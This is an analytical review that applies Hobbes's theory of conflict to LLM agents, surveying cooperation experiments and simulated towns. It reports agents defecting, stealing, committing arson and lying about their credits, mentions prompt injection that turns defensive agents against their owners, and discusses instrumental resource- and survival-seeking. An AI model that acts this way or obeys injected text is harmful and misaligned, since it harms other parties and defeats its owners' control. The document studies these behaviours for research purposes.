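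An enforcer cannot deter an agent by threatening to destroy it if its owner can restore it from the same backup the next day. A penalty has to fall on something the agent's goal depends on, such as its budget or its access to the market. The purchasing agents therefore have less reason than people to start a war, but they may be harder to deter.

Schaefer and Sohn stress that in Hobbes's account the desire for glory motivates even modest people, but a purchasing agent has no pride unless somebody gives it some. An owner might do so by accident, because judging the agent on whether it beats other buyers, instead of on what it pays, gives it the preferences of a dominator.

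Agents that don't seek glory should have fewer pointless feuds. But pride also makes people retaliate even when it leaves them worse off, and others treat them more carefully as a result. An agent that retaliates only when it expects to gain will let small offences pass, and a cheat that knows this can commit many of them. Developers might have to make agents somewhat willing to retaliate even when doing so harms them.

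Hidden motives remain the closest match between Hobbes's people and present agents, but researchers can test an AI model's character a thousand times before anyone deals with an agent built on it, which is impossible with a human stranger. If several hundred agents run on five models, everyone can learn something about most of the population from thorough tests of those five, provided the owners' instructions do not change the agents' behaviour too much. However, agents built on the same model share its faults, so a trick that makes one of them break an agreement will probably work on the others too.

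### When attack is easier than defence

Agents with the same motives can be peaceful in one setting and hostile in another. Jervis argued that the danger of having no common power depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He thought that if defence has a large enough advantage, states of about equal size can hardly conquer one another, so the lack of a sovereign over them matters relatively little. Applying his two variables to agents gives four situations.

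| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell them apart | Waiting is dangerous, and precautions look like threats | Precautions cause alarm, but each agent can protect itself |
| Others can tell them apart | Peaceful agents can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors still profit | Agents have little reason to fear one another |

Jervis measured the advantage partly by whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. In computer security, attack often seems to take far fewer resources than defence. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how an LLM can take seconds to write a plausible but false report of a security flaw, which a human expert then spends hours or days checking. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in supposed bug fixes. In that research, attacking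 cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only around 62% of the attacks. If each attempt has an independent 62% chance of failing, an attacker that tries five times has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

These figures may change. According to the same paper, AI defenders could restore the balance in the long run, although attackers can turn defensive agents against their owners, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agents read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expresses more uncertainty about which way the balance will move, because work on defensive AI can also speed up offensive AI.

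Some of the attackers' advantage comes from how people choose to use their agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that every offensive system it covered could carry out at least some actions on its own, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. The defensive systems that could act on their own generally handled low-risk tasks such as sorting alerts. The survey attributes the gap partly to concerns about safety and accountability, which weigh more heavily on defenders. Requiring a human to approve each defensive step makes mistakes less likely but gives a fast attacker more time.

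Attack and defence are also hard to tell apart. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system probes a network for weaknesses that a defender could fix or an attacker could exploit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents that can attack, because only these can predict what AI attackers will do and match their scale. If owners follow this advice, an agent's ability to break into other systems will be very little evidence of what it intends to do. That puts such agents close to the top left of the table.

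Ordinary trade is safer because an agent can defend itself against a dishonest swap by withholding its side of the exchange, and it loses only the gains from the deal. The marketplace's designer can extend this advantage to other conduct. If a reservation requires a deposit, tying up a competitor's stock costs the attacker money. If the warehouse publishes how much each buyer normally uses, other buyers can tell a sensible reserve from an attempt to corner the supply.

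Jervis also suggested breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones. If two agents swap 100 parts in ten lots of ten, each can see after every lot whether the other has kept its word, and neither can lose more than ten parts to a single betrayal.

### A population trained to be modest

Developers can also try to change the agents' dispositions. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, an agent with modesty *a* cooperates if it expects at least a share 1/2 + 1/(6*a*) of the others to cooperate, and an agent with *a* below 1/3 never cooperates. When the agents' values of *a* were spread evenly from 0.283 to 1, cooperation fell until no agent cooperated.

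Suppose that training makes most of the agents more modest but does not improve the worst, so that *a* is spread evenly from 0.283 to 3. The results below come from applying Schaefer and Sohn's condition to this invented population and are not in their paper.

The range is about 2.717 wide, so 0.05/2.717, or 1.8%, of the agents are unconditional defectors. The share of agents with a modesty of at least *a* is (3 − *a*)/2.717. In an equilibrium with some cooperation, this share equals the threshold of the least modest agent that still cooperates:

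(3 − *a*)/2.717 = 1/2 + 1/(6*a*).

This equation has two solutions. At *a* = 0.35, about 97.5% of the agents cooperate. At *a* = 1.29, about 63% do.

The higher level is stable. If everyone starts by expecting full cooperation, the unconditional defectors defect, then a few of the least trusting agents do too, and cooperation settles at 97.5%. The lower level is a tipping point. If the agents expect 70% to cooperate, 80% are willing to. Once they expect 80%, 90% are willing, and cooperation climbs back towards 97.5%. But if they expect 60%, 49% are willing, and since no agent cooperates when it expects fewer than half of the others to, cooperation then falls to zero.

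Training that fails to change the worst agents can still prevent the war if it makes enough of the others more trusting. But a false rumour that half the agents have started cheating would be enough to make every agent defect, even if no agent's disposition had changed.

Now suppose outsiders enter the market, or some owners replace their agents, so that part of the population always defects while the rest has the same spread of modesty as before.

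| Share that always defects, besides the original 1.8% | Stable level of cooperation | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 63% |
| 5% | 91% | 64% |
| 10% | 82% | 67% |
| 13% | 0% | none |

The stable level falls gradually at first, then disappears when the added share passes about 12.8%, or roughly one agent in eight. Just before that point, about 73% of the agents still cooperate, so the owners might see only a somewhat worse market shortly before it fails altogether.

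These results depend on a generous assumption about how well training works. An agent with *a* = 3 weighs a one-unit gap between itself and its partner as heavily as a loss of three units of its own, and half the agents in this population have an *a* above 1.6.

### The Hobbesian replies

Owners may not want modest agents. When 97.5% of the population cooperates, an agent that ships earns its owner an average of 1.95 per swap, and an agent that keeps its part earns 2.95. The modest agent ships anyway because it dislikes inequality, but its owner may not mind inequality. An owner who cares only about getting parts would prefer a less modest agent, and so would the owner's competitors. By the calculation above, cooperation collapses once about one owner in eight has switched to an agent that always defects.

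Competition between developers could have the same effect without anyone asking for an aggressive agent. If customers compare products by the deals they get, the less modest products will sell better, and developers will train the next versions to resemble them.

This reply is strong for one-off deals between strangers. It is weaker where agents meet repeatedly and others can identify cheats, because an owner then loses business by using an agent that nobody trusts. Competition can favour modest agents in a market with good records and immodest ones in a market without them. If so, training alone will not keep the peace for long where reputation has already failed.

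A deeper reply is that agents can seek power without enjoying it. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of Power after power" because people cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Schaefer and Sohn point out that he derives conflict from this without mentioning any especially aggressive people. In chapter 13, too, he mentions people who enjoy conquest only after explaining why everyone else attacks. Training agents not to enjoy conquest would therefore remove something that worsens the war, but leave what Hobbes considered its main causes.

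AI safety researchers make a similar argument about machines, called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and to gather resources, because it cannot achieve the goal if it is switched off or runs out of money. A purchasing agent could have this reason even if nobody had given it a desire to survive.

An agent's goal determines how much reason it has to build up reserves or weaken competitors. An agent that must keep a factory supplied indefinitely can always make its success a little more certain by doing either. An agent that has to buy 400 valves by Friday gains little from either, and nothing after Friday. Developers can also train an agent to accept being switched off, or limit what it may own. So the argument supports Hobbes mainly for agents with open-ended goals and few limits on how they pursue them. Such agents may be common, however,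 because an owner saves effort by giving an agent a broad goal and leaving the details to it.

Developers face their own dilemma, because they might all prefer a market of modest agents to one of aggressive agents, yet each might still gain by selling an agent slightly more aggressive than the others. Human law could hold them to a common standard, but then a common power would be keeping the peace by regulating the developers.

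Developers cannot set *a* to 3 directly, even if they all want modest agents. They reward an agent for how it behaves in training, and an agent that learns to ship its parts there may not do so in a market that looks different.

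## Do LLM agents cooperate when nothing forces them to?

In a real market, partners, stakes and records all change at once, so it is hard to tell whether a disposition that LLM agents learned in training has carried over. Researchers have therefore studied agents in small games, adding or removing one condition at a time and counting how often the agents cooperate.

### Selfish agents with and without help

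Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several devices that might keep the peace without a sovereign. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played one another in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the parts swap without the key.
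- In a public goods game, each of three players kept one unit or paid it into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper one gained at the other's expense, so each wanted to go just below the other.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest with another, who decided at the same moment whether to share the returns.

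Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points. They labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on, so that the models could not rely on familiar names. One version of each game had no further rules. The other versions each added one of four arrangements: agents played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time; they changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record; they could let a mediator move for them; or they could sign a contract that attached payments to moves. The agents wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use.

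In theory, each of these devices can support full cooperation. For example, grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and here the probability is 0.8. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Device | Average over all match-ups | After selection |
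|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (the partner's own record) | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation (earlier partners' records as well) | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no device, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o often cooperated. Hobbes would have expected this, but the models had been instructed to maximise points, and an agent that follows that instruction and understands a one-off prisoner's dilemma has to defect. The 0.07 figure therefore reflects the models' reasoning and is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger if nobody had told them to be selfish.

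Even agents instructed to care only about their own points cooperated a good deal once cooperation could pay. GPT-5.2 classified the agents' written reasoning and found that they most often cited their own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. Agents can therefore keep agreements without goodwill, as Hume and Axelrod argued.

Judging by average payoffs, repetition secured 77% of the possible gains in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. The public goods game also has a third player, and an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider hurts that player too.

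Selection made outcomes worse without a device and much better with one. In the bare games, it drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, because the others exploited them. With repetition, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99. So owners who switch to whichever agent earns most can ruin one market and improve another. However, the experiment included only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others.

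None of these games lets an attacker disable its victim. A defector gains a few points and then meets the same unharmed partner in the next round. This is the case where *k* is 0 in the earlier illustration of first strikes. The agents also cannot arm in advance or walk away. The results on repeated play are therefore good evidence against Hobbes on cheating, but they are hardly relevant to his argument about anticipation.

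Contracts had a different advantage, since the experiment's software collected every payment. The agents still had to write contracts that worked, and they were fairly good at it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents voted for it and then accepted it. Mediators did a little worse, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand over their move to the mediator even when they would have gained by it.

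### Why reputation did so poorly

Reputation ought to suit software, yet it was much the weakest device in *CoopEval*, and the agents' play suggests how it failed.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when no agent had a record, the models other than Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time. Those defections went on record, and agents then defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in the previous round. This is ordinary punishment, but the agents also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good record therefore didn't help an agent, so agents had no reason to build one.

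The agents' written reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations, a far higher rate than under the other devices. Hobbes would have called this diffidence. The agents never mentioned returning a favour under reputation, though they occasionally did so when partners stayed the same.

The version that also included earlier partners' records did worse than the one without them. It should have done better, because a bare record of defections does not show whether an agent was cheating or punishing a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two past rounds instead of three raised the average payoff in this version from 1.36 to 1.54. A lower chance of further rounds also tended to help, although theory predicts the opposite. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories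 badly. They repeated each condition only three times, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Another likely cause is that each agent judged the records for itself, so the agents had no common knowledge of whom to trust, which Vanderschraaf thinks reputation needs. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a reputation system with a stated rule for which actions count as good. Until someone does, their result is stronger evidence against reputation without shared standards than against reputation in general.

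### Distrust in the stag hunt

In the four dilemmas, an agent may defect out of greed or fear. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which fear is the only reason to defect. With no device, the models averaged a payoff of 3.67 out of a possible 5. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag.

Part of the explanation for GPT-4o may be that it misunderstood strategy. In other games it sometimes worked out the best action, then mixed in the other one to "stay unpredictable". A partner who does this makes hunting the stag riskier for everyone. GPT-5.2's failure is more puzzling. Across the experiments, its explanations contained the least discussion of uncertainty about the other players. Diffidence requires an agent to think about what others might do, so GPT-5.2's failure looks more like inattention than Hobbesian fear.

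Other evidence suggests that distrust does influence some models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested agents that received a score for how similar they were to their partners. A low score made them less likely to hunt the stag, presumably because they could no longer predict the partner from their own reasoning. In the game of chicken, most of the models gave way 90% of the time to begin with, and any similarity score made them give way more often. This somewhat supports the idea that purchasing agents would back down from a costly dispute.

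Reputation, which had failed in the dilemmas, worked almost perfectly in the stag hunt, where its two versions produced average payoffs of 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5. An agent in this game needs only some assurance about its partner, and even a short record can provide it. Contracts did worst of the devices, at 4.33, perhaps because they were too complicated for GPT-4o and Qwen. Selection alone brought the population to the full 5, unlike in most evolutionary models of this game.

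So diffidence seems easy to overcome when the stakes are low. In this experiment, a hunter whose partner lets it down only loses some points, and *CoopEval* did not test whether LLM agents show more diffidence when they would lose more from betrayal.

### When nobody asks for selfishness

Several experiments don't give the agent a goal, so they better test how it behaves by default. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) described the payoffs to the models and told them that everything else, including the best strategy, was uncertain. They ran each game 100 times per model and compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering.

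| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, then o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, then R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% | 96% |

The OpenAI models differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. In a one-off public goods game with four players, the model cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% of the time when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer cut cooperation by more than half. One of its chains of reasoning ended with a reminder to protect its own interest, though nobody had asked it to do that.

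Groups of reasoning models earned less than groups of non-reasoning models. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but GPT-4o then cooperated less and less. Cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below half. Similarly, in Vanderschraaf's simulations, a few defectors gradually make the modest players less cooperative.

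The reasoning model was also less likely to enforce a norm. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o spent points to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 did so in 59%. A population of reasoning models might therefore have more cheats and fewer agents that would accept a loss to stop them.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to be subject to enforcement. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target.

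Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the original experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini chose that group 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee high contributions, since one setting of the reasoning model o3-mini joined it in every round and still contributed only 11 tokens.

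People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Its copies may have behaved well because punishment was possible, as Hobbes would say, or because they were generous. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because agents that never cheat give nobody a reason to punish.

Results from newer models show that reasoning ability alone does not determine whether an agent cooperates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, many of them repeated. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size or reasoning ability. Over successive releases, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%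 in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Owners who upgrade an agent may therefore unintentionally change how it treats its partners.

Models with similar averages could also differ in why they cooperated. The agents knew that the game had ten rounds, so defecting in the last one carried no penalty. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. So publishing a market's closing date would be riskier with some models than with others.

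Reasoning may mainly make a model follow the payoffs more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the other side does. Reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly in this game, while models without reasoning were less consistent. If reasoning does have this effect, better reasoning should help in markets where honesty is profitable and do harm where it is not.

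### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent that cooperates by default may do so out of habit, without weighing its options. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using 3,950 games and five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

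If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and by meeting the target when *p* is above it. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1.

In the original experiment with people, groups met the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing only wastes money. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution out of 40.

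| Model | No risk, goal unstated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A single sentence giving the agents a selfish goal ended most of the pointless giving, so results from agents with selfish instructions, as in *CoopEval*, don't show how agents behave without them. But even with the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini may have been extremely risk-averse. Yet when Huynh and colleagues separately asked these models which strategy paid more on average, the models mostly answered correctly, and their contributions hardly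 changed.

Agents with such a habit might live in peace without an enforcer. They would also be harder for an enforcer to influence, because a fine works by changing payoffs, and these agents responded only weakly to payoffs.

The habit was also fragile in mixed groups. Six copies of Gemini met the target in every game, each contributing exactly its share. With one Qwen agent in the group, they met it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds, which is hardly how a dominator behaves, but it tended to contribute nothing in the last round, leaving the group one contribution short. Groups of Claude agents, which contributed slightly more than they had to, could still meet the target with a Qwen agent among them.

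### Which agents spread

Owners can replace their agents, so a population's conduct depends on which agents owners copy. When pairs interact for a long time, copying the successful agents seems to favour peaceful ones. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, had four Chinese models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. He then simulated populations of 12, starting with four of each kind, and higher-earning strategies spread until one kind took over. Aggressive strategies would win a third of the runs by chance, but with the standard prompt they won between 1% and 9%, depending on the model. Qwen's aggressive strategies were the most ruthless, and they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones because their partners retaliated.

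In larger groups, an agent cannot retaliate against one free-rider without affecting the other members. Whoever contributes less in the collective-risk game ends up with more than the others in its group, whether or not the group succeeds. When Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation in a population of six, Qwen did best because it contributed less. At 90% risk, the selected groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk. Agents in this population also competed with members of other groups, so being in a group that met its target mattered more.

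Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as programs, with either a selfish or a collective instruction. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user could see how well another was doing and copy that user's model and instruction. The agents played anonymously for 20 rounds and knew only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

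The games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game that required half the group to contribute, and a common-pool game in which each player took a little or a lot. The table shows welfare after 2,000 generations of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
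| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. The 23% score fits this pattern, since universal defection would score about 24% in that game. The lowest possible total there occurs when a group falls one contributor short of the target, because nearly half its members have then contributed without any benefit.

Part of the damage comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player that contributes one unit gets back 2/*n* of it in a group of *n*. A contributor therefore loses 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. In a large group, one player's defection is also hard to notice in the count of cooperators, so it provokes little response. The theory of repeated games predicts that cooperation is hard to sustain in these conditions, and the agents had no names, messages or contracts to help them overcome them.

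Giving the collective instruction to only part of the population offered limited protection. When Willis and colleagues combined selfish and collective strategies in the public goods game, without any copying, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy had the selfish instruction, because its selfish strategies cooperated more. In the common pool, though, a group of 64 Gemini strategies reached only half the possible welfare even when all of them had the collective instruction.

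Of these games, the common pool is the most like the purchasing agents' ordering system. It is also the only one in which players can do permanent damage. If every player takes as much as it can from a full pool in one round, nothing is left to grow back.

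## Do simulated societies of AI agents fall into war?

In most of the small games, no agent could do its partner lasting harm, whereas Hobbes was writing about people who can lose their food, land or lives. Several research teams have built simulated worlds closer to the one he described, in which LLM agents can rob or attack one another, or run out of what they need to survive. The results are harder to interpret than those of the games because they depend so much on the rules and prompts the designers wrote.

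### Nine agents and one sovereign

The closest imitation of Hobbes's state of nature is *Artificial Leviathan*, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Nine agents each start with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and eat one unit of food a day. Every day, each agent chooses whether to farm, propose a trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent is only slightly more likely to win. Under the paper's formula, an agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent wins about 60% of the time, so Hobbes's premise of rough equality holds.

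An agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber takes what it wants and should then protect the subordinate from others. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. The table compares behaviour before and after that point, averaged over 85 runs, most of them with one setting changed.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
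| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The designers conclude that their agents closely follow Hobbes's theory, though they claim to have reproduced only its structure, not its psychology. Even this narrower claim is too strong, because the simulation's rules produce much of the result.

Submission is permanent, and an agent that submits brings its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents falls by one with each submission and never rises. Among nine agents, eight submissions create a sovereign, and this will eventually happen as long as agents occasionally submit. Hobbes did allow for a commonwealth that begins with submission to a conqueror, but its subjects can still rebel, and he spends much of *Leviathan* trying to persuade them not to.

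The rules also account for part of the fall in violence. Subordinates cannot refuse a superior's robbery, so a sovereign that robbed a subject every day would add nothing to the count of resisted robberies. Agents also read in their prompt that they can rob superiors and independent agents but not subordinates, so each submission removes a target. A superior can still rob its own subordinates, but this does not raise its social position, which it is prompted to value highly.

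Farming and trade had to make up a larger share of actions once robbery fell, so their growth is weaker evidence than it looks, even though no rule requires it. Excluding robbery, offers to trade made up 22% of actions before the sovereign and 24% afterwards. Agents accepted about a third of the offers before and 30% afterwards, so there is little sign that security made them more willing to trust one another. To find out what the sovereign contributed, the designers would need to compare these runs with others in which agents could rob but not submit, or could withdraw their submission.

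The initial war was also partly scripted. The prompt describes agents as self-centred, free of ethical restraint, suspicious of others and willing to die rather than suffer slander, which supplies Hobbes's three causes of conflict: competition, diffidence and glory. Need can explain little of the early robbery, because an agent with 10 units of land grows five units of food on an average day and eats one. The designers gave each agent a number for its aggressiveness, but changing these numbers had no clear effect, so we cannot learn from the simulation whether a few agents bent on domination would have broken the peace.

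The settings that delayed or prevented a sovereign are more informative. When agents remembered only the previous day, they forgot their earlier defeats and kept resisting. Submission took more than 90 days on average according to one passage of the paper, and did not happen according to another. The designers also varied top-p, a setting that limits the model to its most likely words. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and at the other extreme they chose actions that did not exist, such as "party".

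Hobbes thought reason would lead people towards peace, but these agents fought more as their answers became more predictable. This is probably because their prompt had an instruction to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, which made fighting the most likely response to a robbery.

Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if their last victim had resisted, which resembles Hobbes's first cause of quarrel, the attack for gain. But the prompt mixes his three causes so thoroughly that the simulation doesn't isolate any of them.

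### Five towns with laws and no police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents much more freedom. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and writing. They constantly lose energy and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by presenting their achievements to the others, receive as gifts or steal.

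The prompts and tool descriptions label theft, violence and arson as crimes, and agents can file complaints at a police station, but nothing happens to the accused. The town is therefore a fair model of what Hobbes called covenants without the sword, meaning agreements that no one enforces.

Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same roles and rules. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, published the crime totals on a web page called *Emergence World*.

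| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 |

The totals are supposed to count successful punches, thefts and arsons. The paper reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 237. It also lists one agent's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times but published figures from only one run of each, which they describe as representative. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but such errors are too small to explain the gap between no crimes and several hundred.

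The deaths in the table do not fit a pattern of violence leading to extinction. The Gemini town had the most crime, but none of its agents died. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly harmed one another and died because they neglected their own survival, which is a failure of competence rather than war.

The agents in the Grok town may have died in much the same way. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the published logs and concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lost energy rather than crime. Some agents died with unspent credits that would have kept them alive. Theft could still have hastened other deaths, and the agents did fight. On the first day one Grok agent punched another, which hit back at once. Within 90 minutes a third had threatened the second agent and stolen its credits.

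Of Hobbes's three causes, glory is the clearest in the design. The prompt tells every agent to maintain its "Influence" and lists punching or intimidating others to assert dominance as one way to do it, though it adds that physical violence is criminal. Some roles go further. Anchor, labelled a "conflict mediator", has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, has instructions to take what it can.

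All the towns had these prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain why only some were violent. Claude's agents read the same encouragement and never attacked anyone. This is evidence that the outcome depends on how developers make the agents, at least in a world where attacks cannot kill.

Claude's town was peaceful but not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases of an agent begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. The count is somewhat inflated because the same lie told to five agents counted as five cases.

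### Claude agents among offenders

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Emergence AI reports that the Claude agents, which were peaceful on their own, took up intimidation and theft there, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. If so, we would learn little about how a model will behave in a market by testing it on its own.

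The log of the episode supports a narrower claim. Of the two Claude agents, Lovely committed no offences and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against a Gemini agent called Flora. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the town library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

It looks more like Kade was retaliating than learning to commit crimes. Vanderschraaf attributes a similar strategy to Hobbes and Hume, which is to keep agreements with the innocent but not with known offenders. Kade also did not strike first out of fear. Retaliation could still become dangerous in a larger population, where two agents might disagree about who started a quarrel.

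Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown. The other eight agents committed the remaining 21 while living alongside these two without enforcement. Aggression did not spread through the mixed town as it does through Vanderschraaf's simulated populations.

Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues see this as a sign that peaceful neighbours can restrain an agent. However, the roles may explain part of the difference. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one. Gemini played Anchor and Flora in the mixed town, and both characters had joined the first day's fighting in the Grok town.

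The crime total in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Emergence AI says this happened when seven of the ten agents died, and the agents the town lost included Mira, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Akkil and colleagues consider whether the agents had begun to restrain themselves, but a town with three agents has fewer offenders and victims, so crime could have levelled off even if none of them had learned restraint.

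### One agent told to pick fights

Each town has only one published run, so nobody can tell how much of the outcome was luck. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore rebuilt a smaller version of the town from the published prompts and logs, and ran it 79 times with a later Grok model. They were testing an enforcement system they had designed themselves, but their runs without enforcement are useful here regardless of how well that system works.

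Chance had a large effect on the amount of crime. Three runs with the same rules and no enforcement produced 33, 4 and 0 crimes. The researchers had also adjusted the town until it was about as violent as the original, so the amount of crime is not evidence of how violent Grok agents are by nature, and it is less informative than who committed the crimes.

In the second of their four studies, Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes. Anchor's instructions called for conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a complaint against it as more conflict. The researchers had also rewarded punching or intimidating others with Influence, which affected how much an agent earned from work. When they switched off these effects, crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. Anchor's instructions therefore seem to explain the crime better than gain or the reward for dominance.

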